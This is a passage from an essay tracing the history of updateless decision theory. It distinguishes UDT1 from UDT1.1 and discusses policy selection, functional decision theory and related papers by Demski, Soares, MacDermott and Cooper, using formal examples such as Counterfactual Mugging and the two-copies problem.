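Demski had tried a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent thinks for a short, fixed time, chooses a policy, and then keeps thinking while it follows the policy. This resembles UDT2, since the policy can be to wait. Two years later, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argued that the problem was more fundamental than timing. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, and logical induction, the best available theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematics, guarantees almost nothing about an agent's early beliefs. A policy chosen early may therefore be bad.

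The other half of the argument is about games, where an updateless agent does well against an ordinary one because it can fix its policy first and leave the other to respond. But two updateless agents both want to go first. Each has to choose without looking at the other's choice, and Demski described the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Policies are harder to choose than actions, and the race leaves less time to choose them. Instances of one agent can coordinate because they start from the same prior, but different agents might not share one. Their beliefs may agree after long experience of the same world, but an updateless agent sets that experience aside.

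Demski thought that players generally need to learn which equilibrium they are in, through repeated play or by imagining it. Even that may not be enough, because repeated games have many equilibria, and some are bad for everyone.

One commenter considered how the proof-based agent described earlier would play Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. The agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. The commenter imagined a person playing against an agent powerful enough to simulate them. The person should drive straight on, because the agent will prove that they are doing so and swerve. The agent's defender accepted this result. In this game, then, the agent's extra computing power doesn't protect it against a slower opponent.

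Dai agreed with Demski about both failures and suggested that an agent should use its extra computing power to find better decision theories before relying on any particular one. Another commenter argued that no strategy can be best in every game, because the best choice depends on who else is playing. Demski replied that he was instead objecting that UDT gave no satisfactory way to think about games at all. I think that reply is fair, but the objection then applies to decision theories in general as much as to UDT1.1.

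In 2025, Demski and colleagues returned to the problem of poor early beliefs with a version of Counterfactual Mugging that uses a biased coin. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives it $100 on tails if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. The agent doesn't know the bias, considers every value equally likely, and sees some practice tosses first. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. The best policy is then to pay only if the chance of heads, given the tosses, is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses the agent is indifferent, and after ten in ten it should refuse.

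Now suppose Omega's prediction averages over every sequence of practice tosses the agent might have seen. Each sequence on which the agent is willing to pay raises its chance of winning $100 in every world where the coin lands tails, including worlds with different practice tosses. The best policy is therefore to pay regardless of what the practice tosses show. UDT1.1 uses the evidence from the practice tosses only when Omega's prediction depends on it.

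Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that it can outgrow a bad starting point unless it has a good reason not to. They define a policy using the agent's entire state of belief instead of its observations. This creates a problem, because a sentence listing all the agent's current probabilities is longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to so far. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that extends the agent's beliefs to such sentences, and conjecture that, with further conditions, it would support a version of UDT1 that would still choose one output at a time.

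## How MIRI and later researchers used policy selection

By 2025, when Demski and colleagues argued for going back to single outputs, policy selection had been part of MIRI's decision theory for about ten years. An earlier formal version is in Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). This appears to be the honors thesis on TDT and UDT that MIRI (2014) mentioned on its blog that September, describing the subject as one of its core research areas. With s for the agent's sense data, a for an action, f for a function from sense data to actions, and O_i for the possible outcomes, Hintze's formulas are roughly

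TDT(s) = argmax over a of Σ_i U(O_i) × P(if TDT(s) were a, then O_i | s)

UDT(s) = argmax over f of Σ_i U(O_i) × P(if UDT were f, then O_i)

Strictly, the second formula returns a function, which the agent applies to s to get an action. It differs from the first in that the search is over f instead of a and the probabilities no longer depend on s. Dai made these changes six months apart. He stopped updating in UDT1 and began searching over functions in UDT1.1. Hintze kept Dai's name for the theory, but a reader who compares only these two formulas could easily mistake the two changes for one.

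### MIRI's argument for choosing policies

Soares and Fallenstein argued for policy selection in 2015 with an example called Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher also has a virus that would cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. Once the virus is released, the program can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the program is sure to pay.

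Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a program using causal decision theory (CDT) pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A program that would refuse never faces the demand. Soares and Fallenstein therefore have the agent choose a policy before it considers what it has observed, as UDT1.1 does. They add that a policy selector can always copy an agent that updates, because responding to each observation as that agent would is itself a policy, though the reverse isn't always possible. So policy selection does at least as well as updating when judged from the prior. A program that has already seen the virus and cares only about its losses from then on won't be persuaded by this argument.

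The example doesn't require a search over policies, because the demand is the only observation that matters, so UDT1 would refuse too. The example supports not updating, which Soares and Fallenstein equate with policy selection. They call it the first of two ideas behind UDT and credit Dai's 2009 post, although the algorithm in that post searched over actions.

Soares and Fallenstein also name philosophers who had similar ideas. David Gauthier argued for choosing whole policies in 1994, and Christopher Meacham published a procedure like Dai's in 2010. Soares and Fallenstein place Dai "in the wake of" Gauthier, but they don't claim that Dai drew on Gauthier's work. Dai traced UDT to puzzles about anthropic reasoning.

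The second idea is the logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein treat it separately because policy selection doesn't determine what would follow from a policy. In their Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher obtains the program's original source code before the program can modify itself. A version of CDT that chooses policies still pays, because it considers only the physical effects of its choice, and those can't change the copy the researcher is already studying. An ordinary CDT agent that expected this blackmail might even pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. To see the benefit of refusing, an agent has to suppose that its algorithm returns a different output wherever it runs. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

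They sketch a proof-based UDT that uses both ideas. The algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a policy that provably leads to it. In Retro Blackmail, it first considers the outcome where it loses nothing. It can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, but not that paying does, so it refuses.

### Two versions of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, presented FDT as a rival to the theories that philosophers already debated. Their formula searches over actions:

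FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is its observation, and V is utility. G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence. The "do" operation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it. Here that variable is the output of the agent's own decision function for x. As in UDT1, x determines which output to vary, and the agent does not use it to revise P.

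In their seventh footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they prefer a version that searches over policies. They write that this matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in their paper. In the same notation, the policy version would be

π* = argmax over π of E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = π)]

and the agent would then take the action π*(x).

Their Transparent Newcomb problem shows why they did not need policy selection. The agent can take one or both of two transparent boxes. The small box contains $1,000. A predictor with 99 percent accuracy puts $1 million in the big box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent therefore has two possible inputs, "full" and "empty". Let q be the probability that it takes both boxes on seeing the big one empty. The expected value of taking only the big box when it is full is $990,000 + $10q, and the expected value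 of taking both is $10,010 + $990q. Taking only the big box is better for every q, so the agent can choose its output for "full" without deciding what to do on "empty".

Choosing separately like this fails for Dai's two copies, because they get $10 each only if their outputs differ. The published formula has copy 1 vary FDT(1) alone. Suppose G contains no link between FDT(1) and FDT(2), and P gives each of them the same probability s of being A. For either copy, A is worth 10(1 − s) dollars and B is worth 10s. Both copies make the same comparison and break any tie the same way, so they return the same letter and get nothing. A link between the outputs doesn't help if it treats A and B alike, for the same reason it didn't help UDT1. The policy version sets both outputs at once, so each copy gets $10, as with UDT1.1.

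The published formula is therefore close to UDT1, with a graph in place of Dai's mathematical intuition, and the version in the footnote is close to UDT1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's 2009 post among several works with ideas "reminiscent of FDT", including those of Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn, but the footnote on policies doesn't cite anyone.

They also considered having the agent work out which other decision function it would be best to have and then imitate that function, but concluded that this would not avoid the need for logical counterfactuals. In Newcomb's Problem the predictor has modelled the agent's real function, so the agent would still have to consider what would happen if that function behaved differently and the prediction changed to match. An agent that searches over policies would have to do the same.

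### Why MIRI dropped the name UDT

MIRI's later account connects FDT to Dai's work much more closely than the 2017 paper does. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with notes on the terminology. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, understood FDT as a name for "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory". He thought MIRI had avoided "UDT" partly because the name seemed less likely to catch on and partly because people had used it for many different theories. "UDT 1.1" was less ambiguous but "a bit of a mouthful". Some people also took UDT to include a view about anthropics, and a separate name let readers judge FDT without that view.

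Nate Soares said that the main point missing from this list was that Dai did not endorse FDT's focus on causal-style graphs for reasoning about logical impossibilities. He gave this as one reason MIRI didn't use the name UDT. Speaking from memory, he said that Dai was holding out for an approach based on conditioning on uncertain logical facts, and that this was one reason Dai had declined to be a co-author. Soares added that he didn't want to put words in Dai's mouth.

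Soares had tried to make the formalism general enough to allow Dai's approach, and another footnote in the 2017 paper describes a version of FDT that conditions on its output. Yudkowsky and Soares did not adopt that version because they had no definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical sentences. Both sides preferred the options to be policies, and on this account they disagreed about how to evaluate an option.

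### Separating policies from updatelessness

In the exchange that Bensinger published, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case where an agent that evaluates policies but still updates behaves differently from one that doesn't update. Demski suggested Counterfactual Mugging, where even the policy of paying looks like a pure loss to an agent that has updated on Omega's request.

The two-copies problem makes the opposite distinction. Both copies exist whatever happens, so an agent that learns its number is 1 can't rule out any world. Updating on the number does no harm, but choosing an action instead of a policy does. For agents that use logical counterfactuals and treat the copies and letters alike, the results are:

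| Agent | Counterfactual Mugging | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates, chooses an action | Refuses | $0 each |
| Updates, chooses a policy | Refuses | $10 each |
| Doesn't update, chooses an action (UDT1) | Pays | $0 each |
| Doesn't update, chooses a policy (UDT1.1) | Pays | $10 each |

Demski thought TDT already included the idea of controlling one's policy, which would put TDT in the second row, but Hintze's formula puts it in the first.

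In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli separated updatelessness from the type of counterfactual a theory uses. Their graphs pair each variable with a second variable that determines how it behaves. For a decision, this second variable is the decision rule, or policy. In their scheme, an updateful theory chooses the decision after conditioning on the observation, while an updateless theory chooses the rule without conditioning on the observation. Either kind of theory can evaluate its options evidentially, by conditioning on them, or by tracing their physical or logical effects.

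This gives six theories, and two problems show that the distinctions are independent. In Transparent Newcomb, agents using any of the three updateless theories take one box, while agents using any of the three updateful theories take both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with the same source code, agents using the two theories based on physical effects defect and agents using the other four cooperate, whether or not they update.

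MacDermott and colleagues combine the two features of updateless theories, not updating and choosing a policy, because, they argue, it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an updating agent gains by choosing a policy. The two-copies problem is such a problem, though it has two decisions and their models have only one. Their scheme has no place for UDT1, which doesn't update on the observation but chooses an action. They note that the 2017 formula for FDT selects an action, but treat it as selecting a policy "for simplicity". They credit Gauthier and Meacham with the idea of choosing policies and Dai's 2009 post with the idea of not updating, so their history omits Dai's own move to policies.

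MacDermott and colleagues' comparison of FDT with updateless evidential theory gives some support to Dai's preference for conditioning. An agent using FDT needs to know what would happen if a logical fact were different, and nobody knows how to discover this by observation or experiment. Updateless evidential theory needs only the observed relationship between decision rules and results. They think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

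### Reaching the best policy by other means

An agent may be able to follow the best policy without searching for it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, tried to do this with CDT by changing the agent's beliefs about where it is. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent might be a simulation that the predictor is running. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1 million. If it isn't, taking one box loses $1,000. If the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely, it expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box instead of two, so CDT recommends taking one.

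The method extends to predictors and other agents whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora. A drug prevents Theodora from forming memories, and she has to choose twice, counting as a cooperator only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

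F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if, before each choice, she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

Cooper and colleagues prove that when the dependence is differentiable, as it is here, suitable beliefs make every policy that is best from the prior point of view acceptable under CDT. Worse policies may be acceptable too. Dorothea does best with p at about 0.88, for an expected payoff of about 2.19. But suppose her policy is always to defect. If she is one of the simulations, cooperating won't change the majority, and if she is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. Under CDT she should therefore keep defecting, for an expected payoff of about 2.08. The beliefs allow an agent that already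 has the best policy to keep it, but they don't ensure that an agent will find it. When the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs always works.

In the main version of this problem, the agent can't vary its behaviour with its observations, so a policy is only a probability for each action. Dai's problem of coordinating outputs for different inputs therefore doesn't arise. The method builds on a 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. It is also related to Jessica Taylor's result in the UDT literature that every UDT policy passes a test based on CDT. In a comment on that result, Oesterheld had argued that the best policies also pass a similar test based on evidential decision theory (EDT).

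Demski, Hsia and Rapoport name UDT1 and UDT1.1 in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They prefer UDT1 but still use a policy to define an agent. Demski's essay *coherent care* defends judging an agent by its policy against philosophers who think UDT doesn't conflict with CDT and EDT because it answers a different question. They think UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT and EDT identify the best action.

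Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice for one decision shouldn't make it conflict with the others. He defines a decision problem, much like Dai's world programs, as a function that takes a decision procedure, can call it in several situations, and returns a result. UDT then has the best average results on a broad class of these problems, but only if it has the right prior for each one. The problem doesn't supply that prior, so the agent has to supply its own. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, and Demski considers this a real disadvantage of UDT.
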